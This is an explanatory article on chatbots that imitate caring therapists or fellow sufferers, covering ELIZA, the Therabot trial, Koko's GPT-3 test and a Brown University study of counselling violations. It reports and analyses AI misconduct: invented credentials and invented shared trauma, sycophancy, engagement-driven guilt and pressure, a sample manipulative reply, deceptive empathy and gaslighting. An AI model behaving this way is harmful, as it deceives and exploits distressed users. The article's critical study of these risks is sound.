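# Emotional Manipulation by AI Systems That Imitate Caring Clinicians or Sympathetic Survivors

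## What it means for a machine to imitate care

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write from enormous quantities of human writing. They can write as a therapist who worries about the reader, or as someone who has lived through the same illness, assault or bereavement. This is simulated empathy, meaning language that expresses understanding or concern from a system that, as far as anyone knows, feels neither.

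Simulated empathy can comfort people and help some of them. It can also move them to do things they would not otherwise do, because people in distress tend to trust therapists and fellow sufferers. Machines have played these roles in a clinical trial, on consumer apps and in a covert experiment on the discussion site Reddit. Sometimes people designed the role deliberately, but in at least one training experiment, manipulative behaviour emerged without anyone asking for it.

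### Why people trust clinicians and survivors

Most patients lack the training to judge a psychologist's advice, so they rely on things they can see. A licence shows a patient that its holder passed examinations and practised under supervision. It also shows that a licensing board can end the holder's career and a court can award her damages for negligence. Confidentiality rules let her talk about what she hides from her family. The clinician also has a duty to put her interests first, which most people who give advice cannot promise. Over weeks, this reliance can grow into what researchers call the therapeutic alliance, the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on goals and tasks.

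People trust a fellow survivor for nearly opposite reasons. She charges no fee, keeps no professional distance and seems to have nothing to gain. She knows what the first month is like because she had one. She also risks shame by disclosing abuse or addiction, and listeners reasonably take her willingness to do so as a sign of honesty. No board vouches for her, but relatives and records could contradict an invented past, and she would be disgraced if people learned she had made up a trauma.

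Humans also pose as clinicians and survivors, but doing so takes effort and carries risk, which is most of the reason credentials and claims of experience are worth anything as signals. A chatbot has no licence to lose and no past to get wrong. It can produce a false credential (an untrue claim to hold a licence, degree or professional post) or a false claim of experience, such as having survived abuse or lost a child, as easily as any other text. The company that runs the chatbot may have something to lose, but the user doesn't think she is talking to the company.

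Users do not seem to take this into account. Santa Clara University's *Can AI really care?* describes how Xiaochen Luo, a clinical psychologist, and Smita Ghosh, a computer scientist, analysed Reddit posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist. The posters showed little scepticism. Many thought ChatGPT less prone to bias and error than a professional, and they rarely worried about privacy, although chats with it do not have the confidentiality of therapy sessions. People who post about using ChatGPT this way presumably like it more than most users do, so they probably trust it more too.

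### ELIZA

The first chatbot played a therapist in the mid-1960s, using a dictionary of at most about fifty keywords. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described the program, which he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to show that a computer could hold a conversation in English. It scanned each sentence the user typed for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one and tried to match the sentence against a template attached to that word. In "It seems that you hate me", the template matched "you" and "me" with any words between them. The program put those words into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you", without using the meaning of "hate". If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on".

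The script that Weizenbaum printed as an appendix included a template for sympathy. It listed the words "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" and "sick". If a user described herself with one of them, the program could print "I am sorry to hear you are", followed by the word. The program went through each list of replies in order, so after the next such statement it printed a question about whether she thought coming here would help. It gives these two replies in succession in the paper's sample conversation.

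Weizenbaum made his chatbot a therapist because he needed a speaker who could know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and her psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", she assumes he has a purpose, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient herself supplies this assumption, and that it helps her keep feeling heard and understood. He modelled the script on Rogerian therapy, in which the client leads and the therapist mostly reflects her words back. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, he later said he might have come up with a bartender instead if he had thought for ten more minutes.

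Weizenbaum was alarmed by how well ELIZA worked. He wrote in 1966 that some users were very hard to convince that it was not human, though he gave no numbers. The better-known story is about his secretary, and Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reproduces his two accounts of it, from 1967 and 1976. She had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

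That is a lot to conclude from one anecdote. Nobody recorded what the secretary typed, and wanting privacy while typing about one's life is hardly a delusion. Later writers have also tended to treat her as the same person as the "young lady" of the printed sample conversation, whom nobody has identified and whose lines differ between the archive copy and the published versions. Eliza Archaeology suspects that this conversation is a composite of several. The anecdote still supports the more modest but important point that a person who knew perfectly well she was typing to a machine treated the exchange as intimate. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on emotional AI, makes the same point about current systems, to which users form deep attachments even when fully aware that they are machines. A label reading "this is an AI" may therefore do less than its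 advocates hope.

Others drew the opposite lesson from ELIZA. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, a former collaborator of Weizenbaum's, promoted computer therapy. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths, like telephone booths, where a few dollars would buy a session with an attentive machine. Weizenbaum called computerised psychiatry "an obscene idea" and spent much of his later life arguing that there are tasks computers should not do even if they can. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, answered that using programs as therapists "would be moral if it would cure people". The disagreement is still roughly the same today. McCarthy's test is fair and empirical, but it does not settle what a program may pretend to be while it cures people, or who is responsible when it fails. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist quoted in Smithsonian magazine, said of today's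 chatbots, "They're products, not professionals", which is a complaint about responsibility.

### How a language model takes on a persona

Weizenbaum kept ELIZA's script separate from the program that ran it, so that anyone could swap the therapist for another character or another language. Scripts in Welsh and German already existed in 1966. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that this separation made ELIZA a platform, and that its reputation as a simple pattern-matching therapist understates what it could do. Modern chatbots have a similar division, though the underlying technology is completely different.

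A language model calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text, adds one, and repeats. To do this well across books, forums and transcripts, it has to learn how different sorts of people write, including how a counsellor asks an open question and how a widower writes about his loss. Developers then adjust the model towards replies that people prefer. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) credit this second stage with making the replies emotionally attuned.

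The persona comes last, and it usually consists of additional text. A persona is the character a chatbot plays, with a name, a history and a way of speaking. A company or a user describes it in a few lines placed before the conversation, such as "You are Maya, a trauma counsellor with twenty years of practice, warm and never in a hurry." The model then continues a text in which Maya is one of the speakers. If the user asks Maya where she trained, a likely continuation is the name of a university. Nothing in the process checks whether Maya went there or exists. Developers can train the model to drop the character when asked such questions. This is one example of a guardrail, a limit on what a chatbot will say or support. Without one, a model that gives a false credential is playing its character well. *The Limits of Computation* suggests that this capacity for personas probably led OpenAI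 to release its model as a chatbot in 2022, though the company has never fully explained the choice.

Chu and colleagues collected more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots, which companies offer for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users had posted the screenshots to Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The chatbots showed this attunement by closely mirroring the emotions in users' messages and mostly affirming them, and in some cases they continued to do so as conversations moved into abuse or self-harm. People choose what to post, and the median excerpt was only five turns long, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common this behavior is. The same paper also cites an experiment by Yin, Lee and Kumar in which people felt less understood once they knew that a reply came from an AI. Together with the example of Weizenbaum's secretary, this suggests that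 knowing a machine wrote the reply weakens the effect for many people but doesn't eliminate it.

### How many people turn to chatbots for support

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) provides the best general figure for the United States. In its February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, one in ten used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer used them for companionship. Only about half of American adults use chatbots, so that is roughly one in five chatbot users. Younger adults are more likely to do this. Among all adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

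Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for mental health support vary widely. RAND Corporation researchers found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, about 8.2 million people, had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, up from 13.1% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026). Most of them told nobody. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports a share of 2.7% in a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, and nearly all of those who used chatbots this way also had help from friends, family or professionals. The American survey asked about seeking help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which includes a lot of everyday distress, and its sample ran to age 21. Those differences probably account for some of the gap.

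Survey results vary with the definitions used. An AsiaOne survey, *Would you talk to an AI chatbot about your mental health?* (2026), found that one in five people in Singapore do so. Newsday reports a poll by Elon University and The Washington Post in which 27% of Americans brought chatbots "personal, emotional or social queries", a category that included looking for entertainment. Santa Clara University calls therapy and companionship the most common reason Americans used ChatGPT in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Gottfried and colleagues' finding that four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information and one in ten use them for emotional support.

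*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. This second figure may matter most for the question of manipulation, because it shows that the people who most need a trustworthy listener are over-represented among those who turn to AI for this help.

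In June 2026, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 39% of American adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help lonely people who use them for support, while 19% think they do more to help. Among adults under 30, 49% think they do more to hurt. An opinion poll cannot measure whether chatbots cause harm, but this one suggests that young people are not using them out of naive enthusiasm.

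### What counts as emotional manipulation

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, March 2026 version) sorts most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. That definition fits a machine posing as a human, but not a guilt trip, which the victim usually notices.

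Anne Barnhill treats manipulation as a form of trickery. She defines it as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for such states, typically against that person's interest. A belief falls short when it is false, and an emotion when it does not suit the situation, like Othello's jealousy. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King looked at pressure instead. In their example, a patient takes a drug because her doctor has made clear that he will be upset if she refuses. She is not convinced that she needs it, but she wants to stay on good terms with him and is swayed by his authority.

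Emotional manipulation can be defined as influencing someone through their feelings in a way that bypasses or exploits their judgement, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition covers both trickery and pressure. Appealing to someone's feelings is not manipulative in itself. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body work on the emotions, but few people would call them manipulative, because the fear they cause fits the danger.

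Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot at one in the morning. She has barely slept since her husband left, and she is thinking of cancelling tomorrow's session with her counsellor. The chatbot might reply, "That sounds exhausting. I'd still go, because not sleeping is something a counsellor can help with." This reply offers comfort and then persuasion. It responds to her feelings as they are and gives her a reason that she can weigh and reject.

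Or it might reply, "Go ahead and cancel. Counsellors never charge if you tell them the night before." Many do charge, and she may lose both the money and the session. But this reply is simply an error, because it influences her decision through a factual belief she could check and doesn't act on her feelings.

A third reply might be: "When my husband left, counselling only made me feel judged. Stay and talk to me. I'd worry about you all day if you went." This would count as manipulation on nearly every account. The invented divorce tricks her into feeling kinship with someone who does not exist, the invented worry pressures her to stay, and she ends up without her counsellor.

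In a harder case, the machine keeps the invented divorce but reverses the advice, telling the woman that counselling saved it and urging her to go, which is good advice. Barnhill's clause about self-interest might mean that this doesn't count as manipulation. It still counts under the broader definition, since the woman is acting on fellow feeling for someone who doesn't exist, and she would have every right to be angry when she found out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

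The line between manipulation and comfort is less clear than these examples suggest. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts even soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means as manipulation, and thinks most manipulation is harmless. ELIZA's "I am sorry to hear you are depressed" is a conventional phrase with no request attached, so it seems wrong to call it manipulative. Luo worries that such phrases make people feel connected to a speaker when, as she puts it, "there is no 'I'". Simulated empathy need not steer anyone by itself, but it builds trust that a later message can exploit.

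### Intended and learned manipulation

Intended manipulation is manipulation that a person designed or ordered, for instance by giving a persona a dead brother so that grieving users will open up. Learned manipulation comes out of training without anyone asking for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how quite a simple algorithm could learn to manipulate by trying different content and notifications on a platform's users and keeping whatever raises a target such as time spent. If guilt raises the target, the algorithm keeps the messages that cause guilt. Language models leave more room for this process because developers adjust them towards replies that people like. One familiar result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or their interests.

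Philosophers disagree about whether manipulative behavior that a system learns in training strictly counts as manipulation. Some say manipulation requires intention and call influence without it "manipulation-like." Marcia Baron has a weaker requirement: it is enough to aim at getting one's way and be reckless about how. For Michael Klenk, influence is manipulative when the influencer disregards whether its method shows people real reasons to do what it wants. A system trained only for engagement would meet Klenk's criterion almost by construction.

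The woman with the appointment reads the same sentence, feels the same pull and misses the same session whether a marketing department wrote the line or training happened to produce it. Chavan and colleagues warn that emotionally responsive systems may exploit vulnerable people "inadvertently (or intentionally)". Intent matters a good deal to everyone else because it bears on blame, legal liability and the remedy. A company can withdraw an order, but it has to find a learned habit through testing and then train it away. The distinction can also blur over time. A company that sees in its own data that users stay longer when the chatbot sounds hurt, and leaves the behaviour alone, did not design it, but Baron's word "reckless" fits that company fairly well.

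## A therapy chatbot in a clinical trial: Therabot

In March 2025, the journal *NEJM AI* published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, and Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, led the work at Dartmouth College. Their chatbot, Therabot, composes its replies instead of choosing them from a script. People who used it improved more than people on a waiting list, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. These results are encouraging for treatment, but they also mean that people can come to place the kind of trust in a chatbot that manipulation exploits.

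### How the team built and supervised it

Work on Therabot began in 2019, and the first two versions failed. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), the team trained the first on conversations from peer-support websites, hoping it would learn their consoling tone. When a researcher typed that she was depressed and asked what to do, it replied that it didn't know if it wanted to get out of bed, and then "I just want my life to be over." Many people on those sites write about their own despair, and the model had learned to imitate that instead. Its false claim of experience was an unintended result of training and was unlikely to win users' trust.

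The team trained the second version on transcripts of educational psychotherapy videos. This version performed roughly as well as ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966. It said "Mm hmm, go on" and, usually by the fifth message, traced the user's problems to a parent.

The researchers then wrote their own training data, imagined situations paired with good replies, which took more than 100 people three years. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a close reading of the trial paper, reports that development took over 100,000 hours. The replies drew on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. The team fine-tuned, or further trained, a large language model on these dialogues. To generate each reply, the app sent the model a prompt along with the conversation so far and the user's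 latest message. If the software detected suicidal thoughts, it offered a button to call emergency services or a crisis line.

Staff also read every reply. The Star reports that they did so before the user received it, but The Mental Elf says that they checked afterwards and contacted the user if something was wrong. This matters because checking beforehand would mean the trial tested a chatbot with a human filter. According to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a brief from Dartmouth's own Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

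### Who took part and how much they improved

The team recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. About 60% had a university degree. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, with a range of 1 to 1,557. They used the app for about six hours on average, which Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) equates to eight therapy sessions.

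The trial measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-question form scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.13 points among Therabot users and 2.63 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points.

Dartmouth's announcement led with average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These percentages compare Therabot users with their starting scores, so they include improvement that would have happened anyway. By week eight, people on the waiting list had improved by more than half as much as the users had, without any chatbot. Therabot's own contribution was about 3.7 points. The paper treats a drop of five points as clinically meaningful. The average user improved by more than that, but the difference between the groups was smaller. The threshold is meant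 for individual patients, so 3.7 points is still a decent average effect, though much smaller than "51%" suggests.

For the other conditions, the researchers reported Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.8 is large. At four weeks, d was 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for weight concerns, and at eight weeks it was 0.79 and 0.63. These estimates are imprecise because so few people were included. The 95% confidence interval for weight concerns at eight weeks ran from 0.07 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

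### What an alliance questionnaire measures

The therapeutic alliance is one of the better predictors of whether therapy works, whatever the school of therapy. The trial measured it with a short form of the Working Alliance Inventory, in which clients rate from 1 to 5 how often each of twelve statements is true. Four statements concern the goals of therapy, four the tasks and four the bond. Therabot's average rating was 3.59, with a standard deviation of 1.27, which means many users rated the alliance much lower than the average.

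The statements about tasks and goals make reasonable sense for a machine. For instance, a client can rate whether the sessions give her new ways of looking at her problem, just as she could rate a workbook. It is stranger to rate whether she and the chatbot agree on what she should change, but a program that restates her goal and keeps returning to it does agree in a practical sense.

The bond statements, by contrast, are about whether the therapist likes, respects and appreciates the client, and cares about her even when she does things the therapist disapproves of. As far as anyone knows, Therabot doesn't like anyone. A user who marks "always" gets the same score whether she mistakenly believes it likes her or only means that talking to it feels that way.

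A chatbot's high bond score partly measures how convincing its simulated empathy is. The questionnaire records only the client's impression, so a human therapist who hides boredom well will also score highly, and that impression is what predicts recovery. But a client who believes that her human therapist cares about her is often right, and the therapist's professional duties give her some evidence for that belief.

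The claim that Therabot matched human therapists also relies on a comparison with scores from separate samples of outpatients. The trial had no comparison group treated by human therapists, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI study are probably more inclined than most to get along with a chatbot.

### The bond as treatment and as leverage

Therapists often ask people to do unpleasant things. In exposure therapy, a man who is terrified of phone calls has to make one. He does it partly because he trusts the person who suggested it, and Heinz hopes that a chatbot could accompany patients on such exercises. But after six hours of feeling understood by the chatbot, the man would trust it just as much if its suggestions were bad, such as if it told him that his sister was holding him back or that he needed the premium subscription.

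The bond also keeps people from quitting. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* reports that as many as 96% of users drop out of digital treatments that have no human guidance, and that generative chatbots keep users by responding to emotional cues. Staying in treatment is good for a depressed person, but a company also makes money by keeping her in the app, and usage data don't distinguish between the two.

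Therabot's users grew attached to it. The Star describes some who gave it nicknames and messaged it through the day "just to check in", and several who told it they loved it. The team had trained it to acknowledge these declarations and turn the conversation back to the user's feelings, for example by asking what made them feel that way. This is a standard therapeutic technique, but a company could also use it to keep an infatuated customer talking.

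Jacobson sees the attachment as an asset as long as the chatbot keeps proper boundaries. The computer scientist Munmun De Choudhury told the same reporter that a bond with a machine can be better than no connection. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry journal, accepts that Therabot reduced depression but calls the modelling of this bond "unnerving".

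Whether a chatbot like Therabot treats people or steers them depends on who controls it and what they want from it. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that his team is "never optimizing toward engagement for the sake of engagement". He also said Therabot has a cartoon face and, if asked whether it is a real therapist, answers that it is an AI agent. These design choices guard against deception more than attachment, which Heinz says is "certainly" a risk. Dominic Candido, a psychologist not involved in the project, told the paper that he has a duty to act in his patients' best interests and that an app doesn't really have one. During the trial, oversight by the university and the staff who read the messages substituted for that duty, but a company could copy Therabot's warm manner without employing such staff.

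### The argument from access, and the objections

The case for Therabot starts with the shortage of therapists. Even the best-served parts of the United States have about 35 providers for every 100,000 people, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *What Research Actually Shows About AI Therapy with Dr. Nick Jacobson*, and about a third of those people have a mental disorder in a given year. That comes to over 900 people with a disorder per provider. A therapist with thirty appointments a week would need about seven months to see each of them once. Many psychologists have no openings, and more than a third take no health insurance. Software needs no waiting list, and once it is built, each extra user costs little. It is also available at 3 a.m., when some participants wrote to Therabot about their insomnia.

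This argument bears on the most common objection to the trial, which is that its control group was a waiting list. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, pointed out that the trial can't show whether ChatGPT, or a game of Tetris, would have helped as much. Jacobson called the waiting-list comparison "reasonable enough", since most people with mental health conditions get no treatment. It is the right comparison for a health service that wants to know whether Therabot is better than nothing, but it can't show whether the benefit came from the therapeutic content, the bond, or simply the attention. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, which tends to make a treatment look more effective. About 27% of them were receiving other treatment during the trial.

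Eight weeks is a short time to study depression, which often returns, and the researchers themselves asked for longer studies. The people who built Therabot also tested it, which could bias the results. Jacobson and Heinz co-founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring it into use, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Developers run many trials of new treatments, and random assignment limits this bias. The obvious remedy is for an independent team to repeat the trial.

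The objection about staff monitoring is harder to answer, because it undercuts the argument that Therabot would widen access to care. Staff intervened 28 times among 106 people. At that rate, a million users would need over 250,000 interventions in eight weeks, and somebody would have to read the messages to know when to intervene. Without monitoring, the product would not be the one the trial tested. Heinz accepts this, and says that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. As of August 2026, Therabot was available only in research studies, while anyone could download rival "AI therapists" that had not been tested in a trial.

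### Later trials

Later trials have mostly made the result look more modest. The broadest summary is a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that pooled 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the average effect was 0.21 for depression, on a scale much like Cohen's d, and that a stricter calculation could not rule out zero. For anxiety, the average was 0.14, also indistinguishable from zero, compared with Therabot's 0.84. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, so even these small averages are uncertain.

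The measured benefit depends heavily on the comparison group. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of studies in university students, found effect sizes of about 0.4 for both depression and anxiety when the control group got little or nothing. When the control group used another conversational program, the benefit for depression was no longer reliable, but there were only two such comparisons and both were imprecise, so Torous's Tetris question remains open.

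The best result for the chatbots comes from Anat Schoshani and colleagues, who compared a conversational AI with face-to-face group therapy for distressed university students. Group therapy is a much tougher comparison than a waiting list, but the students using the AI had lower anxiety scores after 12 weeks, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Schoshani and colleagues still think the tool is best used as an adjunct or an early intervention, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

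*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) covers the longest trial, which followed 400 pregnant women and new parents for a year. Half had access to a maternal health chatbot called Rosie and half joined a monthly children's book club. Rosie made no difference to anxiety or depression. This is weaker evidence against Therabot than it seems, because the typical participant began with a depression score of 3 out of 27 and had almost no room to improve.

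*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 users of a commercial therapy chatbot. Symptoms fell substantially on average, and people who reported a stronger alliance early on did better. But 57% of users were in a non-responding group, and the study had no control group. *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial with 102 socially anxious adults, shows why a control group matters. Its two AI therapists, one psychodynamic and one using CBT, both seemed to work well, but people on the waiting list improved so much that neither therapist did significantly better at the end of treatment. The psychodynamic one was ahead a month later. Users formed an alliance with both chatbots early on and kept it throughout. So people can bond with a chatbot whether or not it is doing them much good, and a high alliance score does not show that it is helping them.

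### What the trial did not test

Heinz and Jacobson tested whether Therabot relieved symptoms, and they measured symptoms, alliance, satisfaction and use. None of these measures would show whether it influenced people against their interests. A woman could feel less depressed and rate the chatbot highly, but also have stopped calling her friends because the chatbot was easier to talk to. Heinz says that some users were disappointed when the trial ended, and his team now builds a formal hand-off into the end of each study. Disappointment is much weaker than emotional reliance, though, and could just mean that they liked Therabot. The 13 corrected replies are the closest thing to evidence of bad influence, but it isn't clear from the published accounts whether anyone had acted on them.

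The trial also provides little evidence about people who might be most easily influenced. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* notes that most chatbot studies focus on mild to moderate depression and anxiety and often exclude severe or high-risk cases. It warns that a sycophantic chatbot may affirm delusions or thoughts of self-harm.

To test steering directly, researchers would have the chatbot recommend something mildly bad for users after weeks of friendly conversation, then count how many followed the recommendation. An ethics board would rightly refuse to allow this with depressed patients. Researchers could instead gather some evidence with a follow-up questionnaire on whether participants had cancelled appointments, changed their medication or seen less of their friends during the eight weeks, and whether the chatbot had contributed.

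## Machine-written sympathy: the Koko test and the Brown University study

Everyone in the Therabot trial knew that they were writing to a program. In October 2022, about 4,000 people asked for help on Koko, a free peer-support service, and received sympathetic messages whose origin was less clear. The volunteers who answered them could send replies drafted by GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the test on Twitter in January 2023, setting off an argument about whether machine-written sympathy deceives people. The test provides little evidence on that question, but later studies provide more.

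### How the Koko test worked

Koko passes anonymous messages between people in distress and volunteers, who are mostly other users. Edwards reports in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko's welcome text on the messaging app Discord promised "real people who truly get you".

Koko had automated some of its sympathy before it used GPT-3. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous et al., 2018) described a bot that searched old replies from human peers for the one that best fitted a new user's problem. Koko's assistant, Kokobot, also offered volunteers opening lines such as "I've been there", according to Graber-Stiehl (2023). Volunteers could send that line even if it was untrue, so Koko was already making it easy to make false claims of shared experience.

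In the 2022 test, Kokobot could draft the whole reply. The draft appeared under the words "I'm just a robot, but here's an idea of how I might respond", and the volunteer could send it, edit it or throw it away. In Morris's demonstration, someone wrote about struggling to become a better person. The model's draft began with "I hear you", followed by an acknowledgement that change is hard and an assurance that the writer was not alone.

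Most accounts put the number of messages at 30,000. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* says volunteers sent that many AI-assisted messages. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* says instead that Koko offered volunteers AI assistance on 30,000 posts and that they used it about half the time, which would mean roughly 15,000 AI-assisted replies.

In his thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, Morris wrote that recipients rated AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those humans wrote alone, and that response times halved to well under a minute. He gave a p-value below 0.001, but with thousands of messages even a trivial difference can produce a value that low. He later told NBC News that he had no official data to share. Volunteers also chose when to use the model, so if they used it mostly on easier posts, its messages could get higher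 ratings without being better.

A related experiment somewhat supports Morris's claim. Tim Althoff, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and his colleagues had peer supporters write messages with help from an empathetic chatbot. Recipients rated these messages 20% more empathetic than those written by humans alone, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed*.

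### Who knew what

The scandal came from one sentence in the thread, where Morris wrote that the approach failed "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine". Many readers took "people" to mean the distressed recipients. On that reading, Koko had hidden the machine's role from them, and their ratings collapsed after it told them. A line above Edwards's article said that Koko had used GPT-3 on 4,000 people "without telling them first", and *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* reported that users stopped rating the messages highly once they learned of the machine's role.

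Morris said this was a misreading. He told Gizmodo that "people" meant himself and his team, although NowThis' *When AI Meets Mental Health ... Where is the Line?* (2023) describes him as referring to the volunteers. He also said that AI-assisted replies carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", and New Scientist updated *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) to include this. Scientific American later reported that Koko's leaders found users could often spot the bot's replies and disliked them once they knew. Koko has not released data that would settle the matter.

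If the note did appear on every AI-assisted reply, the high ratings came from people who could read it. The Koko test would then be slight evidence that disclosure doesn't ruin machine-written sympathy. Morris's remark that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty" would describe how the messages felt to the people running the service. He told Gizmodo that GPT-3's replies were well written but "sort of formulaic". *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) makes a similar point in its title. The template is visible to someone who reads such replies all day, but not to a person who receives only one.

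The note was still a poor disclosure, because "in collaboration with" could mean that software had fixed the spelling or written every word. *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reports that recipients got no further details of the bot's role. The volunteers knew they were using a bot's draft, but Graber-Stiehl reports that they didn't know GPT-3 had written it. The early reports were wrong that Koko told recipients nothing, but Morris overstated what people knew when he claimed that "everyone knew about the feature."

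These corrections do less to weaken the complaint about consent. Morris called the feature "opt-in", which was true for volunteers, but recipients could only choose not to read the reply. He argued that the test was exempt from informed consent, at one point because he did not plan to publish the results. He also said that the participants were anonymous and that a human checked each message. None of this let distressed people decide whether to take part. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the bioethicist Art Caplan said that people with mental health problems "require clear consent", and he wanted an independent committee to review such work.

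Koko probably broke no law. Edwards and Gizmodo first wrote that research on people without informed consent was illegal, then issued corrections. The American rules Edwards had cited apply only to federal research, and Morris said Koko had received no federal money. Alex John London, who directs an ethics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, thought an organisation in Koko's position should seek an ethics review anyway. He also asked how Koko had kept people in acute crisis out of the test. Morris answered that Koko always sent users at higher risk to crisis lines. After the controversy, he said Koko was looking into outside review.

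### What counsellors made of machine sympathy

Recipients can say whether a message comforted them but may not notice when it is bad therapy, so a team led from Brown University asked practitioners. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 months of work with seven peer counsellors trained in techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The counsellors wrote instructions telling various language models to practise CBT, then tried the prompted models on themselves in 110 "self-counselling" sessions. They discussed what went wrong in 60 focus groups, which the lead researcher observed.

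The team also simulated 27 sessions from public transcripts of real clients talking to human peer counsellors. They gave a model the conversation up to one of the client's messages and had it write the next reply. Three licensed psychologists reviewed the results. The researchers then sorted the practitioners' comments into 15 kinds of ethical violation, grouped under five themes.

| Theme | Violations |
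|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the client's lived experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Lecturing; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; making clients doubt themselves ("gaslighting") |
| Deceptive empathy | Using phrases that imply a feeling self; posing as a companion to build an alliance |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
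| Lack of safety and crisis management | Favouring users who know enough to correct it; mishandling crises; exceeding its competence; abandoning the client |

One of the psychologists supplied the term "deceptive empathy" for formulaic phrases such as "I hear you", "I understand", "I can imagine" and "I am so sorry", used when a client discloses feelings. In one simulated session, a client whose mother had died said she kept busy at work to avoid her feelings. The model's replies included "Oh, dear friend. I see you" and a claim to "wholeheartedly empathize". The psychologist thought these attempts to build rapport could mislead. A peer counsellor said such words help when a therapist uses them but feel wrong from a machine, because they are "humanizing an experience that is not human."

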